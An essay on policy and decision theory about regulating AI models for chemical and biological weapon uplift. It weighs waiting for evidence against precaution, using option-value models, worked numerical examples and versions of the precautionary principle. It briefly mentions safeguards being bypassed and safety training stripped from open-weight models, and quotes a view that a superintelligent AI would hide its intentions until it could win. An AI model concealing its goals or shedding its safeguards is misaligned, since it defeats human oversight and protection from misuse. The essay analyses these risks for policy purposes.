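# Waiting for Evidence Before Regulating a Hazardous Technology: The Case of Chemical and Biological Uplift

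## The policy of waiting for evidence and the case that tests it

Governments often have to decide what to do about a technology that might be dangerous but has not, as far as anyone knows, hurt anybody. They require a company to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but they let most software go on sale first and step in only if it causes trouble. Governments face the same choice with AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, and one worry is that these models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

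The *waiting policy* leaves a technology unrestricted until evidence shows that it causes serious harm. "Unrestricted" here means free of rules aimed at the technology itself. *Precaution* means restricting a technology, or attaching conditions to it, before anyone has observed or established the harm. Making a chemical weapon is a crime under either policy. The dispute is over whether to also regulate AI models that might help someone make one.

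Whether regulators restrict a technology or wait for evidence, they act without knowing if it is dangerous. Restricting it gives up some of its benefits for nothing if it turns out to be harmless, while waiting leaves people exposed if it turns out to be dangerous. Waiting is also a decision, because the regulator chooses to leave the technology unrestricted while people live with any hazard it poses.

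The two policies differ in where they put the *burden of proof*, meaning which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under the waiting policy, the people who want a restriction lose. How often they lose depends on the *evidentiary bar*, or how strong the evidence must be before a restriction is allowed. A waiting policy with a very low bar is hard to tell apart from mild precaution, so much of the argument is about how high the bar should be.

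The policy has serious defenders. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect the objections to it and to similar bills. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the mass-casualty kind from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. In a separate article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued more mildly that only "highly committal" policy needs to rest on risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues criticize this camp but rightly warn against treating it as a bloc, since someone can object to one expensive law because the evidence for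 it is thin without opposing every rule until people die.

### Why waiting is easy

Waiting is the default because it requires no action. A restriction needs a legislative majority, a budget and a definition of what it regulates. It also makes enemies at once, since companies know who delayed their products, while the people a later accident would hurt do not lobby for it because they do not know they would be the victims.

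The harm from waiting also tends to come later and fall on people other than those who decide to wait. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts prepared for governments, points out that developers have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Officials similarly have less reason to prevent harm that would occur after their terms end.

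Some evidence suggests that voters make this worse. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although they estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 of later damage. However, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters want preparedness more than legislators suppose. If so, some of the neglect comes from politicians misreading their voters, which is a more hopeful explanation, though the neglect will continue until politicians correct that mistake.

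Psychologists have a further explanation, *omission bias*, which is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. In the classic demonstration, *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent all of those deaths, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students had to name the highest rate of vaccine deaths at which the government should still make vaccination compulsory.

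If all that matters is how many children die, any rate below 10 is worth accepting, so the answer should be 9. Only 9% of the students gave that answer. Another 57% gave answers between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept any deaths from the vaccine. Ritov and Baron then changed one detail, so that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The number of children saved at each rate stayed the same, but 47% of the students now accepted the maximum.

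A follow-up with 28 students bears more directly on waiting for evidence. The students heard that a small group of children was especially susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, that no test could identify these children, and that the overall risk was unchanged. This information had no bearing on the decision, yet the average vaccine death rate that students would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to about 4.4 per 10,000. A matching gap in knowledge about who was susceptible to the *disease* did not change the average. Missing information therefore made the students more reluctant to act only when it concerned the effects of acting. A regulator who reasoned the same way would treat doubts about a rule's side effects as a reason to wait, but would not treat doubts about the technology as a reason to act.

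It is uncertain how far this applies to real regulators, because the cases were hypothetical, the groups were small, and some students objected to compulsory vaccination itself. Ritov and Baron also mention earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias, which makes it harder to attribute official inaction to omission bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show either an omission or a bias. A preregistered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), pooled 21 samples and found a moderate overall effect of a little under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Omission bias is probably real, but ordinary political incentives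 seem to explain better why governments wait.

The reasons waiting is easy do not show whether it is a good idea, because they apply equally to harmless and lethal technologies. In either case, the legislature needs a majority to act, and any victims are unknown and in the future. These reasons therefore cannot help a regulator work out which kind of technology it faces. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to put off regulation. That is a good reason to look hard at who is asking for delay, but it does not make delay wrong in a new case, since a policy can be both convenient and correct.

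### Chemical and biological uplift

*Uplift* is how much more able a person is to do something harmful with a tool than without it. Chemical and biological uplift is the help an AI system gives someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Most discussions focus on novices with bad intentions, though Bengio and colleagues note a continuing debate about whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly makes experts more efficient.

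A chatbot could matter even though much of the relevant science is already in libraries and on the internet, partly because a novice often does not know what to look for or how to fit it together. A language model can gather scattered material into one answer, adjust it to the user's situation and respond to follow-up questions. Bengio and colleagues add that models can supply some *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how people normally gain in a laboratory, including help in finding out why a procedure failed. Developers train their models to refuse hazardous requests and add filters, but researchers have found ways around these defences. With an *open-weight model*, whose parameters the developer has published, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

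On the other side, a would-be attacker who has the knowledge must still get equipment and regulated materials and then carry out difficult physical work. Some experts think these obstacles continue to stop novices.

This is why many people in the debate prefer to talk about *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds to that already posed by existing tools such as search engines and textbooks. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should leave the existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto also centred its advice on marginal risk, but it treated the lack of conclusive evidence as a reason to look for policies that would generate more.

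Uplift concerns one person and one task, while marginal risk concerns the whole of society. A model might make a novice far better at a step that never stopped anybody, which would add almost no risk. But a slight improvement at the step where most attempts fail could matter even if only a minute fraction of users meant harm, because at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues' review.

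Reports on AI usually discuss chemical and biological weapons together, but waiting for evidence can be much more dangerous when the agent is contagious. A chemical release stays local and harms only the people who come into contact with it, so the toll depends on how much is released and where. A contagious agent spreads from person to person, so the toll can keep growing long after the release and far away from it. Biological agents that are not contagious behave more like chemicals in this respect. The harm from even a terrible chemical attack would be limited, and governments could change the rules before the next one. With a contagious agent, the event that supplied the evidence might also be the catastrophe that the evidence was supposed to help prevent. A standard of evidence that may be reasonable for chemical weapons could therefore be reckless for contagious agents.

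### What would count as evidence

People who want evidence before regulation do not always want the same kind of evidence. The most demanding standard is *observed harm*, meaning that someone used a model and an attack or a serious attempt followed. This standard requires the least guesswork, but investigators would still have to determine whether the model made a difference or whether the attacker would have managed with a search engine.

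*Measured uplift* comes from experiments in which researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. They cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues explain that even publishing a study that comes too close to doing so could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and someone then has to argue that the results apply to weapons. The results so far are mixed.

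The easiest evidence to gather is *measured capability of the tool alone*. Testers put questions to the model and score its answers, with no human user involved. In one such study, which Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Testers can produce a score like this before a model goes on sale, but it does not show whether a novice could ask the right questions, understand the answers or do the laboratory work.

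Capability scores can be available early, but it takes many inferences to get from a test result to actual harm. Observed harm requires almost no inference, but that evidence is only available once there are victims.

Much of the disagreement is about which of these should count. Lofgren's letter cites the lack of observed harm, while Casado demands something closer to measured uplift. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra safeguards, without waiting for an attack, because their testing could not rule out that the models had reached dangerous levels of capability. All of these people could agree on every fact about what current models do and still disagree about whether "the evidence" is in. The California group noted that experts, too, often disagree about how to interpret a model's capabilities and how those capabilities turn into risk.

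### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem for governments the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The previous year's edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more bluntly that if capabilities jumped suddenly, waiting could "even make mitigation impossible".

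Evidence arrives slowly for several reasons. The best models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft and bring into force. Developers do not publish everything they know about their training data and internal tests. Tests before release are also a poor guide to how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Better science would help with some of this, but it would not make legislatures faster or companies more forthcoming.

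The dilemma describes the problem fairly, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately stop there because their remit excludes policy recommendations. But it leaves out how bad each mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it, which is what a regulator most needs to know. A legislature can repeal a bad law, perhaps with difficulty, but nobody can take back an open-weight model. The wording also implies that governments have no effect on how quickly evidence arrives. Casper and colleagues disagree, arguing that when regulators delay even transparency rules for companies for lack of evidence, they make that evidence harder to get.

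The argument over chemical and biological uplift comes down largely to three claims:

1. Governments should leave language models alone until someone shows that they have caused serious harm.
2. A language model is a *general-purpose tool*, useful for a very wide range of tasks, harmful ones included. It may well help a weapon-maker, but so do paper and electricity, and nobody proposes to restrict those.
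3. That reasoning proves too much. Applied evenly, it would also excuse technologies that almost everyone agrees should be under some control.

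## When waiting is worth its cost

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a problem closely related to the evidence dilemma, mostly for decisions about land and pollution. They asked when someone who expects to know more later should delay an irreversible action. The answer depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be and how hard it would be to reverse.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Nobody can restore the land afterwards, and people don't yet know how much they will come to value it untouched, but they will learn more with time. They showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for leaving the land alone for now. The economist Claude Henry reached the same result that year.

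Suppose building now earns 3 in the first period, and in the second period the development brings either a gain of 10, with probability 0.6, or a loss of 10, with probability 0.4. Building now has an expected value of 3 + 6 − 4 = 5. If the planner waits but learns nothing before the second period, building then has an expected value of only 6 − 4 = 2, so the planner should build now. But a planner who will find out which case holds before deciding can build only in the good one. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which makes it better than building now.

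The gap between 6 and 2 is the *quasi-option value*, often shortened to option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

The example follows the layout in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), which Fisher and Hanemann wrote to clear up a confusion. In their model, option value is always positive, but the net benefit of leaving the land alone may not be. If building earned 5 in the first period instead of 3, building now would be worth 7 in total, and the planner should do it even though it is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher had already said that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

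In the literature on option value, waiting means delaying an irreversible step. But a government that waits to regulate may let companies take irreversible steps in the meantime. Option value is a reason to choose whichever policy leaves more options open, and sometimes that policy is a restriction.

### Learning and caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that the prospect of learning more justifies more caution today only for some decisions. He compared people who hold the same beliefs but expect better or worse information before their next choice. Expecting better information discourages a choice that fixes everything afterwards. It also discourages a planner from paving farmland that can't be restored. But Epstein got no clear answer for a household dividing its wealth between spending and saving, even though money once spent is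 gone. A household that will know more later can use its savings better, which could be a reason to save more or to save less.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines a case closer to regulation, in which a product may turn out to be toxic and its damage grows with the total amount consumed. The prospect of better science has two opposite effects on how much people should consume now. They will be able to adapt later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back today. But their future exposure will also depend on what the science finds, and people who save as a precaution against such uncertainty will consume less now.

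The balance depends on the utility function v, which measures how much people value each level of consumption. Economists measure *risk aversion* as −v″/v′ and *prudence*, the strength of the motive to save against future risk, as −v‴/v″. In the main cases that Gollier and colleagues solved, better information justifies consuming less today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a common family of utility functions with a constant γ, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't establish whether the condition holds.

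In the numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 under the added constraint that nobody can clean up the toxic stock faster than it decays. With γ = 2 and no such constraint, better information raised early consumption.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary for preferring flexibility, so the preference can hold even when the conditions don't. They consider the true exceptions to be special cases that probably matter little in practice. Gollier and Treich still call the economic basis for "more uncertainty, more flexibility" weak.

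Most of this dispute concerns how much of something to consume when past consumption keeps doing damage. Whether to allow the release of an AI model is closer to the yes-or-no choice that Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied, where their result is secure. One complication still applies, which is that precautions can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad on this problem. A society that installs pollution controls and then learns that the pollution was harmless cannot instantly get its money back. Regulation has the same problem if a rule is hard to repeal.

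### A two-period model

A simple model with two periods can include both kinds of irreversibility. A technology is dangerous with probability p, and if it is dangerous, it causes society harm H in each period in which it is unrestricted. A restriction prevents this harm but eliminates benefits worth c per period, where c is smaller than H. Between the two periods, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous. The parameter i is the chance that a release cannot be undone, and r is the chance that a restriction stays in force after everyone knows it is unnecessary.

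Under the waiting policy, the expected harm in the first period is p·H. In the second period a safe technology costs nothing. A dangerous one goes on costing H if nobody can undo the release, and otherwise the government restricts it at a cost of c. The total is

p·H + p·[i·H + (1 − i)·c].

A government that restricts at once pays c in the first period. It pays c again if the technology is dangerous, and also if the technology is safe but the rule stays. The total is

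c + p·c + (1 − p)·r·c.

Taking p·c from both totals and collecting terms shows that restricting now is better when

p·H·(1 + i) > c·[1 + p·i + (1 − p)·r].

The condition gives the following results for the invented values c = 10, H = 600 and p = 0.01. The last column shows the probability of danger above which restricting becomes the better choice.

| Chance a release cannot be undone (i) | Chance a needless rule stays (r) | Left side | Right side | Better choice | Restrict if p is above |
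|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | Wait | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 10.1 | Restrict | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 19.9 | Wait | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 20 | Wait | 1.7% |

If the release and the rule are both easy to reverse, waiting is better, because the expected harm of one unrestricted period is less than the loss from one restricted period, and the government can change course afterwards. If the release is irreversible, the expected harm doubles and restriction becomes the better choice. But if the rule is just as permanent, waiting is better again.

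The first and last rows have the same threshold because i equals r in both. Whenever the two are equal, the extra terms cancel and the condition reduces to p·H > c, the test for a single period considered alone. So irreversibility changes the decision only if one mistake is harder to undo than the other. People who stress that a released model can't be recalled and people who stress that regulations are never repealed each consider only half of the calculation. If the release is certain to be irreversible, restriction is the better choice in this example only when the chance that a needless rule survives is below about 19%.

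A longer future makes the gap much wider. If the second stage lasts ten periods instead of one, restriction is justified above about a 0.15% probability of danger when the release is permanent and the rule can be removed, but only above about 16% when the release can be removed and the rule is permanent.

### When only use teaches

The discussion so far has assumed that the truth comes out whatever the government does. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*, as opposed to *dependent learning*, where the activity itself produces the information. An oil company often has to drill to find out whether there is oil. By contrast, researchers can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without developing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, but said that it depends on the facts of each case.

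Suppose that p is 0.02, that governments can reverse both decisions freely (i = r = 0), and that only deployment reveals whether the technology is dangerous. One unrestricted period now has an expected harm of 12, while a restriction causes a loss of 10, so a government that looked only at the present would restrict. It would learn nothing, face the same odds in the second period and restrict again, for a total loss of 20. If it waited instead, its expected loss would be 12 in the first period plus 0.02 × 10 in the second, or 12.2. The government should therefore allow deployment, because what it learns in the first period lets it avoid an unnecessary restriction in the second.

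A restriction that prevents all learning is exactly as harmful as one that can never be repealed. This is a serious argument for waiting, and it does not depend on optimism about the technology.

The case for waiting depends on deployment being the only way to learn. If controlled trials also reveal the truth, a government that restricts loses 10 in the first period and 0.02 × 10 in the second, for a total of 10.2, which is 2 less than it loses by waiting. It could therefore spend up to 2 on the trials and still do better by restricting. If the trials settle the question only some of the time, they must do so in about 80% of cases for restriction to be better. Restriction is also better if nobody can undo the release, even when deployment is the only way to learn, because the government then loses 24 by waiting and 20 by restricting.

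All these figures depend on p and H, which nobody knows for a rare attack. The thresholds in the table differ by factors of two, and no method of estimating such probabilities is nearly that accurate. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to argue about than for settling the argument. It also treats a 1% chance of losing 600 as equal to a certain loss of 6, which defenders of maximin or other rules against ruin reject for catastrophes.

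Other simplifications matter as much. Real rules prevent only part of the harm, and a national rule does little to limit harm from a model that a foreign company releases. Governments can also restrict some uses of a technology and allow others. Evidence seldom arrives all at once between two decisions.

### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Two papers by economists apply this reasoning to AI and reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, each sector using it has some chance of being unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, since a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

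If a disaster is coming at all, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so society learns from each year without one that a disaster is less likely to come. The probability μ that one will come falls at the rate λ·μ·(1 − μ). A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain outweighs the expected loss from being unable to abandon it if it proves harmful. Sectors where the potential damage is low should adopt it first, and the others should follow as society grows more confident that it is safe.

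Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average, and that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen only to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

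A better technology should spread more slowly, because faster improvement also means faster growth in the damage, and when the long-run benefits are very large, a few years' delay gives up little by comparison. The opposite holds in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The length of the delay also depends on parameters that are still very uncertain, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge.

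Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm comes to light only through use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Full adoption would therefore show for certain whether AI is harmful.

Gans finds that the prospect of learning favours faster adoption if adoption is reversible. This can hold even for a pessimistic planner, who expects the harm to outweigh the benefit. The comparison of 12.2 with 20 above is an example of his result. With those costs and no discounting, a pessimist should still deploy if the probability of danger is between about 1.7% and 3.3%. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which laboratories can discover the harm without any deployment. The table shows how each kind of learning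 changes first-period adoption, compared with a planner who will learn nothing.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, can be faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether adopting a technology helps society learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has evidence arriving at the same speed however many sectors adopt, so early adoption adds no knowledge, whereas in Gans's model learning requires adoption. Gans's case for speed is also strongest when adoption is fully reversible, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that some of it is not. They say that early adoption might help society learn, but leave this for later work.

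Chemical and biological uplift seems easier to study in a lab than most of the harms Gans has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Those harms depend on how millions of people behave, and he is right that this is hard to predict from lab studies. But researchers can run controlled trials to test whether a model helps a novice, without releasing the model to the public.

Wide use also gives clear evidence of danger only when an attack happens, and if attacks are rare, a year without one reveals little. Suppose a dangerous model would lead to a visible attack in only 5% of years. A year without an attack would then lower a 2% probability that the model is dangerous to about 1.9%, whereas in Gans's model a quiet period of full adoption lowers it to zero.

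Trials do not show how many people would try to misuse a model or how well police and suppliers would stop them, so some deployment may be necessary to find out. Fisher and Hanemann point out that if a little development reveals most of what there is to learn, even learning that depends on development justifies only a little of it. A developer could give a model to a limited group of users, or offer it to everyone through a service that the developer can shut down.

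### Releases that nobody can recall

How far a release can be undone depends mostly on how the developer makes the model available. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model, so i is close to zero unless someone steals the parameters. For an open-weight model i is close to one, because even a ban on hosting it would not remove existing copies. Newer models will overtake it, but this reduces the danger only a little, since an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. Better defences, such as faster vaccine production, would do more to reduce the danger from old copies.

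In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts much of this but still argues for waiting. He thinks campaigners should spend political effort on preventive limits only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. He believes a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks bioterrorism probably doesn't, because AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He argues that the first small AI-assisted attack would lead governments to ban open-weight models.

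This argument is better than it may first appear, because although released models can't be recalled, a ban after a small attack would still keep later, stronger ones from being released. But this works only if a small attack happens in time. Alexander says the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm governments anyway. Both replies are guesses, and a first attack with a contagious agent might not be small.

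He also estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. In that time, researchers can study what people do with a closed model, and what it can do in trials, before the irreversible release of an equally capable open-weight model. But six months is not long to run a trial, interpret the result and pass a rule.

Restricting open-weight releases also has a real downside. In Alexander's comparison, people who own their AI are like free yeomen, and people who need a company's permission to use it are like serfs. Someone who fears that kind of dependence will put a high value on c, and no estimate of biological risk alone will change their mind.

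### Rules that outlive their reason

Defenders of open-weight models often object that "temporary" limits end up staying in place. Regulators are cautious people who get blamed for accidents but seldom for lost benefits, and regulation tends to accumulate. Some campaigners also want the permitted size of AI models to shrink over time. Some of these critics say they would worry much less if safety advocates could credibly promise to push for limits that loosen by default.

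In the two-period model, this objection is a claim that r is high, and it deserves the same weight as the claim that i is high. If a release is permanent and the probability of danger is 1%, waiting is the better choice even when a needless rule has only a one in five chance of surviving. But the objection usually rests on a general impression of how regulators behave, and legislators can influence r when they write the rule.

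The usual remedy is a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, must then win a new vote. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because it had a ten-year limit and Congress did not renew it. But Congress repeatedly renewed parts of the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire at the end of 2005.

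Sunset clauses can also end a rule that people still need. With the same numbers, if release is permanent and no needless rule would survive, the expected loss from restricting is 1.9 lower than from waiting. If a needed rule lapses, it adds a loss of 590 in the second period. The technology has only a 1% chance of being dangerous, so a certain lapse would add 5.9 to the expected loss from restricting. The sunset clause removes the advantage of restricting if a needed rule has more than about a one in three chance of lapsing. An expiry date works best if someone has to produce new evidence before that date.

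Acemoglu and Lensman propose a related device, a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with low potential damage adopt the technology freely but bars sectors with high potential damage from using it until a fixed date. They prove that some such policy improves on leaving firms alone, because firms adopt too early when they ignore part of the harm they do to others. They also calculate the ideal tax on use, which eventually falls to zero only if λ, the rate that governs learning, is higher than the technology's growth rate. If AI capabilities grow faster than λ, a rule may still be justified years later.

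Waiting can also lead to rules that are hard to repeal. Alexander expects governments to respond to the first attack with a panicked ban, and he may well be right. Legislators who write a rule in the weeks after an attack are unlikely to give it an expiry date.

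## When precaution should apply to harms not yet seen

To use the two-period model, a regulator needs to estimate the probability that the technology is dangerous. For a harm that nobody has seen, that estimate may be little better than a guess, so some regulators turn to a *precautionary principle*, a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. The principle has many versions, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

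### Rio and Wingspread

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a joint statement of a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and the statement appears in its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

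| | Rio Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence | May fall short of full scientific certainty | May leave some causes and effects not fully established |
| Response | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after a look at all the alternatives |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |

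A government that accepts the Rio Declaration gives up only one reason for inaction, the lack of full scientific certainty. It can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or the evidence is weak. Critics call such weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial, since hardly anyone demands certainty. But the declaration does conflict with the strictest waiting policy, under which regulators do nothing until someone has been hurt.

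The Wingspread statement calls on governments to act but sets no minimum size of harm and no limit on cost. SEHN adds that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which nobody could do for a language model or even a kitchen knife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* offers a milder reading, in which proponents must show safety only up to an agreed threshold. It also reports Alessandra Arcuri's good argument for putting at least part of the burden on proponents. A company may prefer not to know whether its product is safe if the product counts as safe until proven otherwise, so requiring the company to show safety gives it a reason to study the product.

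### What a usable rule has to fix

The economist Alan Randall reduces precautionary principles to one general form: when the evidence for a threat is stronger than E and the threat is worse than T, the remedy should be more potent than R. Nobody can apply the rule until E, T and R are specified.

A precautionary rule for language models depends on the evidence it requires, the threat it addresses and the response it triggers. If a story that a chemist finds believable about a single poisoning were enough to justify a ban, the rule would remove both chatbots and chemistry textbooks from the market. If the threat were a pandemic, and a controlled trial in which novices did better with the model triggered a filter on hazardous requests, the rule would demand little more than some companies already do. Both rules are precautionary, so saying that one is for or against precaution leaves most of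 the policy unspecified.

The three settings also depend on one another. A less burdensome remedy needs less evidence to justify it. Randall would require even less for a remedy that is likely to produce evidence, which favours rules that make companies test their models.

In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent because every option carries some risk, including inaction. If a regulator holds back a new medicine until it is certainly safe, patients may die without it. Restricting AI models may slow the search for vaccines, but leaving them unrestricted may help someone make a weapon. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both restricting the models and leaving them alone.

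This objection is decisive against a literal reading of the Wingspread Statement but much weaker against a rule with thresholds, because often only one of the options crosses them. Defenders of precaution have therefore spent most of their effort on where to set the thresholds.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

One precise form of precaution is *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. But it can lead to absurd choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

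It is also not always obvious which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink there. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so the right choice under maximin is to leave the lake alone. Under *minimax regret*, which minimises how much worse off people could be than if they had chosen correctly, the right choice is to treat it. Unnecessary or useless treatment loses 5, while failing to treat a lake that treatment would have saved loses 7. Hansson considers maximin the properly precautionary rule, but many people would consider treating the lake the precaution.

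Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, accepts that maximin is a bad general rule and limits it to cases that meet four conditions. He builds on criteria that John Rawls had suggested and adds the requirement that the threats be realistic:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
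3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. The requirement that there be little to gain matters most, because it excludes the cases where maximin looks foolish. It also means that a regulator must ask what would be lost by taking a precaution before calling it justified, a step that campaigners for strong precaution often skip.

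Not everyone accepts that these conditions define precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) identifies a few practices in navigation that match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule. Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that the best reason to give bad outcomes extra weight is an aversion to risk itself, which makes sense even when the probabilities are known. If she is right, Gardiner's requirement that the odds be unknown is too strict, and a regulator with a good estimate of a small chance of catastrophe could still lean towards caution.

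### Steel's tests

Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly, by turning his objection into a test. Steel requires a precaution to be *proportional*, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is *consistent* if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it, and *efficient* if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

To apply this rule, a regulator picks a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. The regulator then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. Suppose a believable story is enough. One such story links AI models to a pandemic, but another links a ban on them to a pandemic that better vaccines would have stopped. The rule then both recommends and forbids the ban, so the regulator must demand better evidence or choose a milder measure.

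Unlike maximin, this procedure works for moderate harms and when regulators have some idea of the odds. Its weakness is that two regulators with different safety targets will end up with different rules, and Steel's tests provide no way to choose between the targets.

### Is precaution irrational?

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, attacks precaution on other grounds. He claims to prove that the principle contradicts other principles that any rational decision-maker should accept, not that it contradicts itself.

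He starts from a version of the precautionary rule so weak that he thinks no supporter could refuse it. If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither chance is negligible, people should prefer the option where catastrophe is sufficiently less likely. He then assumes that if an option becomes more likely to bring a good result and less likely to bring an excellent one, some reduction in its chance of catastrophe will exactly make up for this. So two options can be equally good even though one is more likely to end in catastrophe, but the precautionary rule requires people to prefer the safer one.

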